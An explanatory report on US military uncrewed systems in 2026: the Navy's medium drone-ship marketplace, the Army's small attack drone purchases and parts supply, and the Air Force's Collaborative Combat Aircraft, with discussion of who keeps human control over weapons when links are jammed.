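In July 2020 the Navy gave L3 Technologies a contract worth about $35 million for one medium prototype. Options for eight more would have brought the total to $281 million, or about $31 million a vessel. The contract covered surveillance and electronic warfare, and the Navy did not announce a weapon.

Until 2025 the Navy planned separate medium and large uncrewed surface vessels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), lawmakers worried that the engines might not survive an ocean crossing and that the software might not be mature enough for a vessel to sail itself. In 2025 the Navy merged the two programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), planned in three designs. According to press reports, its weapon would probably be the Mk 70, a container with four launch cells that can fire missiles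 such as the Tomahawk.

Gassler said the first batch of MASC vessels, Block 0, would have been converted from existing ships. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence law to bar the Navy from ordering Block 0 vessels until the Navy secretary certified that they were purpose-built to sail without people. The Navy cancelled MASC in March 2026. The condition refers specifically to MASC Block 0, so it does not clearly apply to the programme that replaced MASC.

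Gassler justified cancelling MASC by saying that it would have meant another 12 to 18 months of prototypes, with the full programme starting in fiscal 2029, even though companies had already built suitable vessels with their own money. She expected the change to put production vessels in the fleet at least a year sooner. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired the hearing, agreed that the Navy had been slow but warned that shipyards needed steady demand rather than "another pivot".

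Gassler told the senators that someone in her job would probably stay for four to six years. The Navy fired her on 5 August, after eight months, and Christopher Miller became acting head of the office. His title, Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Robotic and Autonomous Systems, is easy to confuse with that of the Pentagon-wide drone manager.

### How the marketplace works

The Navy replaced MASC with a "marketplace", a recurring contest in which companies offer vessels they have already developed. The first round opened in March and closed on 17 April. Entrants had to submit a design, a test plan, and a business and manufacturing plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy nixes MASC program, unveils new MUSV ‘marketplace’ amid Golden Fleet push*. Each vessel had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres) at 25 knots in moderate seas, with 25 metric tons of payload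 on deck.

Companies submitted more than two dozen designs, and the Navy chose seven for trials at sea. The U.S. Navy (2026) promised $15 million to each company whose vessel completed the trial. A successful company could also receive a production order without competing again. The Navy uses "other transaction" agreements for both stages because they are exempt from many procurement rules and easier for new companies to enter.

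| Company | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Galliano Marine Services | Order for 10 vessels |
| Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) | Order for 10 vessels |
| Saronic Technologies | Order for 10 vessels |
| Leidos | $15 million; eligible for later orders |
| PacMar Technologies | $15 million; eligible for later orders |
| Sea Machines | $15 million; eligible for later orders |
| Birdon | No order |

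HII will build a vessel called Romulus, and Saronic has launched its first Marauder. All three winners are using yards in Louisiana. Military Times lists Birdon among the companies that completed testing, but The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, citing USNI News, reports that it did not meet the requirements. The second account fits better with the prizes, since neither outlet lists Birdon among the companies that received $15 million.

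The marketplace moves the cost of failed designs from the Navy to companies and their investors. Under the earlier approach, the Navy paid for prototypes whether or not it later wanted the class. Now a company must have a vessel ready before it can earn anything, and a losing finalist receives $15 million, well under half of what the Navy pays for one MUSV. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Picks Seven Contenders for Medium USV Program* (2026) points out that the October deadline limited the contest to companies with a finished design and probably a hull under construction. This favours companies with rich backers, such as Saronic, which has put hundreds of millions of dollars into expanding its yard.

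Two MASC competitors, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, sued in July after failing to reach the sea trials. They claim that the Navy did not follow its own selection criteria. Relying on investors to pay for prototypes is a risk for the Navy as well as the companies, because investors will be less willing to fund the next one if they do not trust the judging.

Once the Navy orders 30 vessels, it takes back much of the risk. It will be responsible if the vessels break down after three months or if their software cannot handle a missile container. The Navy could reduce that risk by leasing. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026) that they were considering vessels that contractors would own and operate.

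A second round, which opened on 23 September, does not require high speed or refuelling at sea. Miller said he had relaxed the requirements to keep enough companies competing. The Navy will assess proposals as they arrive over five years. Slower vessels should be cheaper and easier to build, but they may not keep up with the warships they are supposed to accompany.

### What the trials tested

In the first round, each vessel had to travel more than 360 nautical miles in roughly 26 hours after a single instruction from a control station. The Navy also assessed whether each vessel could detect other vessels and hazards and obey the international rules for preventing collisions, which determine who gives way. At least six vessels from different builders met the requirements, which is good evidence that the basic navigation works.

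It was still a short trial for a ship meant to cross oceans. The trial covered 360 miles in 26 hours, an average of about 14 knots. The requirement is 2,500 miles at 25 knots, which would take 100 hours. The Navy may have checked speed and range separately. The collision test is also hard to interpret because the published results do not include how many ships each vessel met, and a vessel that meets little traffic has few chances to make a mistake.

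Endurance may be the harder problem. A crew spends much of its time at sea changing filters, tightening fittings and fixing small leaks. On an MUSV, a fault that a sailor could repair in an hour may end the voyage. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 therefore requires every contract for medium or large uncrewed vessels to include a test in which the propulsion or electrical system runs continuously for 720 hours (30 days) without any maintenance. The Navy may not accept a vessel until the Navy secretary certifies a successful test. Until then, it may pay no more than 80 per cent of the contract in financing payments, or 90 per cent to a small business.

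The required test is almost 28 times as long as the 26-hour voyage, and no result for the three winning designs had become public by early December 2026. The law's wording allows a weak test. The Navy can run the machinery on land, using equipment that is representative of the vessel but is not exposed to a month of waves and salt water. The law also lists the two systems as alternatives, so a builder could arguably comply by testing only one.

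None of the published trial criteria concern weapons. Miller said he chose the winners for "the optimal mix of autonomy performance, design, production schedule and cost". The Navy therefore ordered 30 vessels based on how they sail and will have to establish later how well people can control any weapons they carry.

### Sensors and missiles in containers

Trinque described the MUSV as a fairly simple vessel that carries more sophisticated equipment in standard 20-foot or 40-foot containers. Each container would draw electricity and cooling water from the ship and exchange data with it through a common connection. In principle, a crew in port could replace a radar with a missile launcher without rebuilding the vessel, and the same container could go on a frigate.

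The Navy tried something similar with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small crewed warship with interchangeable equipment, and it went badly. When Kaine asked what had changed, Trinque replied that the earlier programme had combined new ships, new weapons and a new kind of modularity until it "collapsed under its own weight". This time the Navy is asking companies to fit existing systems into containers. That removes one source of trouble, but the autonomous ship and the link through which people will control a weapon on board are still new. In April the Navy had only one specific payload requirement, from the Pacific Fleet.

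Gassler and Trinque compared MUSVs to the Navy's old Scouting Force, the cruisers and destroyers that searched for the enemy ahead of the main fleet before and during the Second World War. An MUSV could carry radar, listen for submarines, act as a decoy, relay messages or hold extra missiles for a crewed ship. Commanders would accept a greater chance of losing it because no sailors would die.

Scott also pointed to Ukraine, whose drone boats have driven much of the Russian fleet away from the western Black Sea. Trinque agreed that the Ukrainians had done "a marvelous job" but said theirs was a local problem in a limited area. The Pacific is far larger, which is why the Navy wants bigger vessels and worries more about range.

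### The uncrewed squadrons

The Navy assigns sailors to MUSVs even though the vessels have no crew. Its uncrewed surface vessel squadrons are the tactical units. They answer to Surface Development Group One, which answers to the Commander of Naval Surface Forces, the officer responsible for preparing surface ships and their crews. These units prepare the vessels, then supply them to the operational commanders who run missions. A new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center will develop tactics and training, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*.

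Most of the squadrons' experience with medium vessels comes from Sea Hunter and Seahawk, two prototypes about 41 metres long. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research developed them, and they are based in San Diego. They acted as remote sensors for crewed ships in the 2022 RIMPAC exercise and in two exercises in 2023. The Navy has learned from this how to operate two prototypes with a great deal of attention from specialists, but the experience is weaker evidence that squadrons can keep dozens of vessels from three builders running at the same time.

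The Navy has also used smaller drone boats in recent operations. Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee that her office had signed five contracts in about two months to support both Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran, and the fleet responsible for Latin America. Two were for more boats, some of which arrived within a week. The other three paid contractors to keep operating vessels owned by either the contractors or the government.

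Contractors can run a surveillance boat without taking part in decisions about force. If the Navy leased armed medium uncrewed surface vessels (MUSVs) on similar terms, it would have to separate the contractor's job of sailing the vessel from the military's authority to fire.

### Who would order a missile launch

In written testimony, the Navy promises that crewed ships will "assure command and control" of uncrewed vessels in the most difficult combat conditions, but it does not specify which officer would decide to fire from an MUSV. The trials showed that one instruction from a control station can start a long voyage, but firing a missile requires current information about the target and someone with authority to attack it.

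The Congressional Research Service describes large uncrewed vessels as extra magazines for crewed ships. In the simplest arrangement, an officer on a destroyer would select a target, and the destroyer would send the launch order and target data to a launcher on the MUSV. This would be a semi-autonomous weapon. The lack of a crew on the MUSV would make little difference to human control, except that nobody would be aboard to notice a malfunction or stop the launch by hand.

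This arrangement stops working when an enemy jams the link. The MUSV can then hold its fire, leaving the Navy without those missiles when it may need them most, or its software can fire under conditions that someone set earlier. The second option could turn the same launcher into an autonomous weapon and require senior review, although the directive exempts some supervised weapons used for self-defence. Keeping a crewed ship close enough to maintain the link would avoid the choice, but would bring sailors nearer to the danger that the MUSV is meant to keep them away from.

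The Navy could reduce the uncertainty by making human control a purchasing requirement. In a recent contest for smaller boats that can shoot down drones and helicopters, for example, the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for human-in-the-loop controls for arming, firing and aborting, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems*. The unit is running the contest with the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Military operators are to spend three weeks in Virginia testing the chosen boats against airborne targets while the testers jam signals.

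Those tests should reveal more about weapon control than a long voyage would, because they will show how the operator's controls work when communications are poor. But the requirement applies only to one contest, with up to $40 million in prizes, and not to the MUSV programme. The contest's secondary aims include autonomous patrols and strikes on targets at sea and on land, so buyers may later want the same boats to perform those missions.

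### Uncrewed submarines

The shipbuilding plan also includes 16 extra-large uncrewed submarines by fiscal 2031, at a cost of $1.1 billion. The Navy requested $135.8 million for the first two in fiscal 2027. At about $68 million each, they would cost more than the MUSVs ordered in September. The Navy's existing programme for submarines of this size is Orca.

Uncrewed submarines will be harder for people to supervise than surface vessels. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether swarms of small underwater drones could threaten aircraft carriers, Trinque said that they could, but that they would be harder to coordinate than flying drones because they cannot rely on radio underwater. A submarine can also lose radio contact with its human operator simply by diving, without the enemy jamming that may cut off an MUSV. If the Navy arms these submarines, it will have to decide whether they must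 come up for permission before attacking or may act on instructions given before they dived.

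## The Army's small attack drones

The Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 each for small attack drones in early 2026. At that price, it could buy 8,000 of them for the roughly $40 million that the Navy pays for one medium drone ship. The typical model is a quadcopter, which has four propellers. A soldier flies it by first-person view (FPV), using live video from a camera on its nose. It is a one-way attack drone, meaning that it destroys itself when it hits its target. Hegseth wants every squad to have cheap, expendable drones, which would give them to ordinary infantry rather than a few specialists.

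### The July 2025 memo

Hegseth set that goal on 10 July 2025 in a memo to senior commanders, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). He also rescinded a 2021 policy on how to buy and fly drones while obeying a law against certain foreign models, and a 2022 policy on exceptions to the Pentagon's list of approved drones. He could not rescind the laws on foreign drones, so units may still buy Chinese drones or critical parts only for limited purposes, such as testing or counterterrorism.

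The memo moved much of the authority over small drones down to colonels and Navy captains. They may now buy drones, test them, train with them and clear them to operate, as long as the drones stay off the Pentagon's networks. They cannot delegate this authority. After testing, the first general or admiral above them may approve large purchases from American companies and add the drone to the approved list, which lets every other unit buy it.

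Hegseth also reclassified drones weighing up to about 55 pounds (25 kilograms) as consumables, so units account for them roughly as they do ammunition rather than aircraft. He exempted these drones from most airworthiness rules and ordered the Joint Chiefs to drop them from the joint minimum training standards, leaving training to each service. These changes make sense for a machine that flies once, but the exemptions depend on a drone's weight, not on what its software can do. They apply equally to a drone that a soldier steers all the way and to one that picks its own target.

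The memo set short deadlines for checks. The boards that review weapons for safety have 30 days to respond to a request to arm a small drone, and battery certification should take a week. Hegseth wanted new software on drones within hours of an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval, and he wanted AI models retrained every night on the day's data. The Pentagon is to rate contracting officers on speed, flexibility and responsiveness. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, so the directive still applies.

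### The Drone Dominance Program

In December 2025 Hegseth announced the Drone Dominance Program to buy the drones. The program has $1.1 billion, which ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Picks 25 Vendors for Drone Dominance Phase I* traces to the 2025 reconciliation law. Congress has already provided this money, unlike most of the money DAWG requested for 2027.

The programme has four phases, each with a trial called a Gauntlet. Military operators fly the companies' drones, and the Defense Innovation Unit publishes a ranking. The ranking also reflects each company's production capacity and supply chain, according to DroneLife (2026). The highest-ranked companies receive orders. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* set out the original plan, in which the number of companies would fall from 12 to five over the four phases, while orders would rise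 from 30,000 drones to 150,000 and the price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300.

The Pentagon has already departed from that plan. It invited 25 companies to the first trial and chose 11. The table uses the timetable in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

| Trial | When and where | Companies tested | Companies chosen | Drones |
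|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet 1 | February to March 2026, Fort Benning, Georgia | 25 | 11 | About 30,000 ordered |
| Gauntlet 2 | Late summer 2026, Fort Carson, Colorado | 19 | 9 | About 60,000 planned |
| Gauntlet 2.5 ("bomber" drones) | Planned for October 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gauntlet 3 | About six months after Gauntlet 2 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gauntlet 4 | About six months after Gauntlet 3 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

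About 100 soldiers, marines and special operations troops took part in the first trial, with no more than two hours of training on each drone, according to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones*. In one test they sent drones at targets 10 kilometres away. The Defense Innovation Unit later disclosed that only 24 per cent of the drones flew that far. That figure seems to cover all the entrants, so the 11 winners may have done better. It is still a poor result for a trial that led to an order for 30,000 drones.

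The second trial went much better. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs, and all 11 designs tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Some of the improvement must come from selection, because the Pentagon had held a qualifying round in June with 49 companies and 79 designs.

Only three of the 11 winners of Gauntlet 1 (Skycutter, Neros and ModalAI) were among the top companies in Gauntlet 2. The other eight, listed in Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Selects 11 Finalists For Potential Orders After First Gauntlet*, were on neither of the September leaderboards. Such turnover gets the Pentagon newer drones, but it is hard on a small company that expanded its factory to fill the first order and has no second one.

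### Orders, deliveries and changing targets

In early June the programme's public leaderboard showed orders for 20,000 drones, short of the 30,000 target, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). The article attributed the gap to third-placed Napatree, which had not yet received a contract. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Napatree's order would have had to be about four times as large as that of second-placed Neros. The Pentagon put the number ordered at 30,000 in a release around 17 June, reprinted in Alaska Native News as *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

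The two accounts agree more closely on deliveries. Tech Times counted 2,400 drones shipped by Neros, of which the Pentagon had formally accepted 1,040, and about 560 shipped by the other nine companies. The Pentagon said it had accepted a first batch and that nearly 2,000 more drones had shipped. By either account, companies had shipped about 3,000 drones, a tenth of the order, roughly three months into a five-month delivery schedule. No later total had come to light by early December.

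In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports. The Pentagon did not identify them as Drone Dominance purchases, so they may be in addition to that program's drones.

The programme's overall target has shrunk, or at least is now stated more cautiously. The headline of the Army's account of the original plan gave a figure of more than 300,000 drones. In February 2026 Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’* gave about 340,000 by 2027, while ExecutiveGov gave more than 200,000. The Pentagon used the lower figure again in June and September. In written testimony to the Senate, Owen West, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, gave the target date as January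 2028.

The programme can reach the lower figure of 200,000 drones without making them any cheaper, because the Pentagon's planned orders of about $1 billion would buy that many at the starting price of $5,000 each. Buying 340,000 would have required an average price below $3,000. By June the Pentagon had raised its target for the final price from $2,300 to about $3,000. Tech Times reported that the second phase would bring at least $300 million in orders. If the Pentagon spends exactly that on 60,000 drones, it will again pay $5,000 each, although officials described the new drones as cheaper.

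The first two phases account for about 90,000 drones, leaving more than 110,000 for the last two. On the current timetable, Gauntlet 4 would take place around autumn 2027. If companies again get five months to deliver, the last drones would arrive in early 2028.

### SkyFoundry and the million drones

An Army spokesperson told Military Times (2025) that the service wanted to field at least one million drones within two to three years, confirming what Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had told Reuters. The Army planned to do this by partnering with companies and by making drones in its own depots and arsenals under a pilot programme called SkyFoundry.

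A month earlier General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, had promised that SkyFoundry would make 10,000 drones a month "by this time next year, if not more", MeriTalk reported. At that rate, or 120,000 a year, SkyFoundry alone would have needed more than eight years to make a million, so most would have had to come from industry.

Under the plan, Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois would make the frames, Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania the electronics and motors, and Red River Army Depot in Texas the propellers. Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky would build prototypes based on soldiers' suggestions. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Schadlow opposed a related proposal in Congress for a government-owned factory that would produce up to a million drones, arguing that it could undercut the innovative companies the Pentagon was trying to attract.

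The Army soon moved in her direction. In March 2026 Rich Martin, who manages supply chains at Army Materiel Command, called SkyFoundry "100 percent a commercial partnership". He conceded in Defense Daily's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’* that neither the Army nor the country could yet make enough drones. By July the Army had switched from building whole drones to making their parts, according to Defense Daily's *Army Rapidly Boosting UAS Component Production At Tobyhanna*. The SkyFoundry name was still in use in September, when a supplier announced work for it. There is no sign that the Army reached 10,000 complete drones a month, and it has not published a count towards the million.

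Making parts may be the more useful job. The depot aims to make more than 500,000 motors and, by fiscal 2027, between 500,000 and one million circuit-card components (Defense Daily, *Interview with Col. Ben Kilgore, commander of Tobyhanna Army Depot*). A quadcopter needs four motors, so 500,000 would equip 125,000 drones. The Army is also paying Siemens Government Technologies $80 million to modernise a motor-parts plant at Anniston, Alabama (Jamison, 2026, *Army Taps SGT for $80M UAS Parts Facility Modernization Deal*). Hadrian Automation is setting up a second parts plant near Red River that should be finished by March 2027 (DVIDS, *Army accelerates advances manufacturing with contracting award at Red River*).

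### Motors, magnets and batteries without China

American companies can design a good FPV drone fairly quickly, but finding parts for 200,000 of them without Chinese suppliers is much harder. The Pentagon intended the Gauntlets to reveal this problem. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* describes the growing orders as a way to expose shortages of motors, batteries and radios.

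In April 2026 the programme announced restrictions that go further than the law and will take effect in stages. They cover magnets, batteries, circuit boards, semiconductors and germanium, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. Germanium matters because many thermal cameras have germanium lenses, and the second Gauntlet added night operations.

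A new American factory making brushless motors for these drones could still lack American magnets. The motors need strong rare-earth magnets, and China has restricted exports of rare earths. The Army has chosen an American start-up, Vulcan Elements, to supply SkyFoundry's magnets, but *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that the company is still building its large plant in North Carolina.

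The Pentagon is also offering conditional backing for an $820 million expansion of component production by Performance Drone Works, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. The company took part in the first Gauntlet but was not among the winners. The $820 million is nearly three-quarters of the Drone Dominance budget, which suggests replacing Chinese parts could cost about as much as buying the drones.

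### Getting drones into units

In early 2025 the Army had assigned 300 to 400 drones to its brigade combat teams under Replicator, according to Airforce Technology's *Pentagon must consider force structure in mass drone rollout*. Each of these brigades has more than 4,000 soldiers. The article reports that the Pentagon had not explained how it would distribute hundreds of thousands of new drones among units. In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to put uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026. A division has many thousands of soldiers, so it can meet that order with a few drones while some squads have none.

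Units were still learning the basics in 2026. On 20 May, an infantry battalion in Washington state held its first live-fire drone strike exercise for a platoon, using a Neros Archer. The Pentagon also runs drone competitions to share tactics and find skilled pilots (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions*). A permanent supply of operators depends on the robotics careers that Hegseth has told the services to create.

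Two hours of training was enough for operators to show which drones were easy to fly. It is much less clear that two hours would teach a soldier to tell an enemy truck from a civilian one on a flickering screen, or to know when to call off an attack. Poor flying will cause crashes in training, but poor judgment about targets may not show up until combat.

Radio frequencies are another bottleneck. Tech Times lists 433 megahertz, 900 megahertz and 2.4 gigahertz as typical FPV bands, and Wi-Fi also uses 2.4 gigahertz. A platoon flying several drones needs separate control and video channels for each one. In the 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered faster frequency approvals and at least three national ranges where units could train with drones over varied terrain.

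The Pentagon was still announcing its preferred warheads for the drones in June 2026, as the first drones arrived. It wants warheads that fit any drone in the programme, so that a unit can change suppliers without changing its explosives (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*).

### How a drone reaches its target

In a typical attack, a soldier launches the drone towards a reported enemy position. The operator searches the area using the drone's video and decides what to hit. With a basic FPV drone, the operator then steers it by hand until it explodes, so a person controls the attack throughout as long as the radio works.

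A drone is most likely to lose its radio link near the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the target and the enemy has a jammer of equal power beside it. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. With one kilometre to go, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's, and with 100 metres to go it is about 9,800 times as strong. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies help, but the link still becomes harder to maintain as the drone approaches. Even without a jammer, the drone may lose contact when it drops behind a hill or a building.

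One solution is to replace the radio with a cable. Skycutter's Shrike 10 Fiber, which won the first Gauntlet with 99.3 points out of 100, unwinds up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre behind it. The fibre carries the operator's commands and the video, and a radio jammer cannot interrupt either. Tech Times credits the drone's success to this resistance to jamming. However, DroneXL (2026) reported in March that jamming would be among the additions in the second phase, so the first Gauntlet may not have tested that resistance properly. The fibre may instead have helped the Shrike at distances where other drones lost radio contact. Fibre also adds weight and can snag or break.

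The other solution is terminal guidance, in which the drone finishes the attack by itself. While the video is still clear, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores what the vehicle looks like and finds the same pattern in each new image. If the vehicle drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left, and if the vehicle is moving, the drone can aim ahead of it. None of this requires a radio link. The software can lose the vehicle in smoke or switch to a similar one next to it, and after the link fails nobody can correct the mistake.

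### Where guidance becomes target selection

A drone that attacks only the vehicle its operator marked is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. A drone is an autonomous weapon if the operator gives it an area and a general description, such as "armoured vehicles", and the drone chooses which vehicle to attack.

Jamming pushes designers towards the autonomous version because simple terminal guidance starts too late. In an image 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree view, a tank seven metres long takes up four or five pixels at a distance of one kilometre. That is too few for an operator to recognise it or for software to follow it reliably. At 100 metres it takes up about 45. But in the example above, the jammer's signal was already 81 times as strong as the operator's at one kilometre, so the drone may lose contact with its operator before the operator can mark a target.

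A zoom lens would let the operator choose a target from further away, but would add cost and show less of the surroundings. A fibre-optic cable would keep the operator in control to the end. Software that searches for targets by itself needs neither a cable nor an early choice by the operator, and one soldier could launch several drones equipped with it at once, but it is the only one of these options that takes the choice of target away from a person.

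Designers face a similar decision about what a drone should do when it loses track of the vehicle its operator marked. It can crash harmlessly or search for the same vehicle again, and either way it keeps to the operator's choice of target. But if it can attack any similar vehicle, it is choosing a target that nobody approved. An abort button offers little protection, because the jamming that cuts the drone off from its operator also blocks the abort signal.

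The Pentagon describes the 200,000 drones it plans to buy as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but has not specified what the AI will do. It could keep the drone steady, follow a marked vehicle or select a vehicle on its own. The 2025 memo lets colonels test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the test takes place in a controlled environment. Software that passes such a test could later run on an armed drone. The memo's fast route for updates includes an automatic cybersecurity check, but no automatic check that the drone recognises targets correctly. An update that let an armed drone choose its own targets would generally need senior review, but the people installing it might not realise that.

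## The Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which Hegseth left under Air Force control, is meant to carry extra missiles and sensors for crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered its first production models, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril (the prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). In September it named the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury, and set a new target of at least 500 CCAs by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that this is more than the Air Force's other recent plans called for.

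### What the jets are for

A fighter carries only a few missiles, and firing them may require its pilot to fly within range of the enemy's. A CCA could fly ahead, search for enemy aircraft and fire while the pilot stayed further back. It could also jam radars or draw fire as a decoy.

Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). They also expect to save on maintenance, because operators can do much of their training in simulators. The Air Force could lose a CCA without losing a pilot, but the aircraft still costs far too much to treat as ammunition, as the Army treats its small drones.

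### Production before the first missile shot

The Air Force hired five companies in 2024 to design Collaborative Combat Aircraft, then chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, as AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports.

Weapons tests began in February 2026, when the YFQ-44A carried an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. Testers then used simulations to check the data link between aircraft and missile and to confirm that the aircraft obeyed its operator's commands, according to the U.S. Air Force in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. On 15 July the YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-42A was due to fire one later in the year, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM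 Missile*.

The jet launched a real missile at a digital target, so the test showed that it could do so on command, but not whether a CCA could find an enemy aircraft in a crowded sky or tell it from an airliner.

By then the Air Force had committed to production. It announced the contracts on 17 June, four months ahead of schedule and four weeks before the first live shot. Like the Navy with its drone ships, it ordered the aircraft before anyone had shown in public how well people could control the weapons on board.

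The contracts cover the first three production lots. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force would not disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft each company will build. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the numbers would depend partly on how well the companies deliver, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Anduril finished its first production aircraft in July.

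### Price and the 2027 request

The Air Force once aimed to pay $20 million per CCA, according to Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV*. The trade publisher Shephard Media estimates that procuring the first 150 will cost about $4.5 billion, or $30 million each, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors. The two prices may not cover the same things, since procurement budgets often include spare parts and support equipment.

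For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested about $2.5 billion for CCAs: $996.5 million to buy them, $150 million towards the following year's purchases and $1.37 billion for research and development. Primary Ignition's total of $2.37 billion leaves out the $150 million. The $996.5 million would buy about 50 aircraft at $20 million each, or 33 at $30 million.

Congress had not appropriated this money by early December. The House version of the annual defence bill would cut the research request by nearly $137 million, or about a tenth, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

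The stopgap law's limit is a more immediate problem, because the Air Force requested only $15 million for CCA procurement for fiscal 2026, less than the price of one aircraft. Research money might cover the first aircraft under Anduril's contract, which are for testing and validation. Buying hundreds of CCAs will require a much larger procurement budget.

### How many, and by when

The Air Force has published several targets since 2023, some for the first batch (Increment 1) and some for the whole fleet.

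| Date of figure | Number of CCAs | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | Notional eventual fleet | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2025 | More than 100 | Planned orders for the first batch over five years | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2026 | More than 150 | Purchases by the end of the decade | Military Times |
| June 2026 | About 1,000 | Long-term goal | Military Times |
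| September 2026 | At least 500 | Aircraft in service by 2032 | Primary Ignition |

The figure of 1,000 came from assigning two CCAs to each of about 500 advanced fighters. A fleet of 500 CCAs would provide only one per fighter.

Reaching 500 aircraft by 2032 would still require a steep rise in production. If the Air Force had only 150 by the end of 2030, it would need another 350 in two years, or 175 a year. The June figure is for purchases, while the September figure is for aircraft in service, so production would have to rise even sooner. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink nevertheless said the service might exceed 500, according to Báo Mới.

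Most of the 500 will probably have to be Vengeances and Furies, because the second batch is still at the concept stage. The Air Force picked nine companies for that batch in February 2026, and more than 20 remained eligible for awards, according to Defense Daily's *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2*. *Up to six designs could move ahead* (Novelly, 2026) reports that concept work could end by May 2027.

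The Air Force also wants 500 cheaper drones by 2032 to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper, which it uses for surveillance and strikes. Báo Mới reports a target price of $10 million each. Together the two programmes would give the Air Force about 1,000 new uncrewed aircraft within six years.

### Flying autonomy and mission autonomy

A CCA needs software for two jobs. Flying autonomy keeps the aircraft stable, in formation and clear of other aircraft, so a mistake can cause a crash. Mission autonomy plans how to carry out the pilot's orders, including where to search, which CCA should follow which contact and where to fly to get a good shot. If it makes a mistake, the person who authorises a missile launch may be shown the wrong aircraft as a target.

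The Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission software under separate contracts. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately." The aircraft and software connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface.

In simplified terms, the mission software selects a point for the aircraft to fly to and a direction to aim a sensor, then sends those commands through A-GRA. The aircraft's own flight controls work out how to adjust the control surfaces and engine, then report back. Another company's mission software can send the same kinds of command, so the Air Force can change the software without redesigning the jet.

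In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had integrated outside software into both prototypes. On the YFQ-42A, Sidekick, a program from RTX's Collins Aerospace, carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). The YFQ-44A received software from Shield AI but had not yet flown with it, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026), published later that month. The announcement was therefore stronger evidence for the interface on the YFQ-42A than on the YFQ-44A.

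Six companies can compete for mission software contracts over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier for the first batch by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a useful combat capability that reflects feedback from its users.

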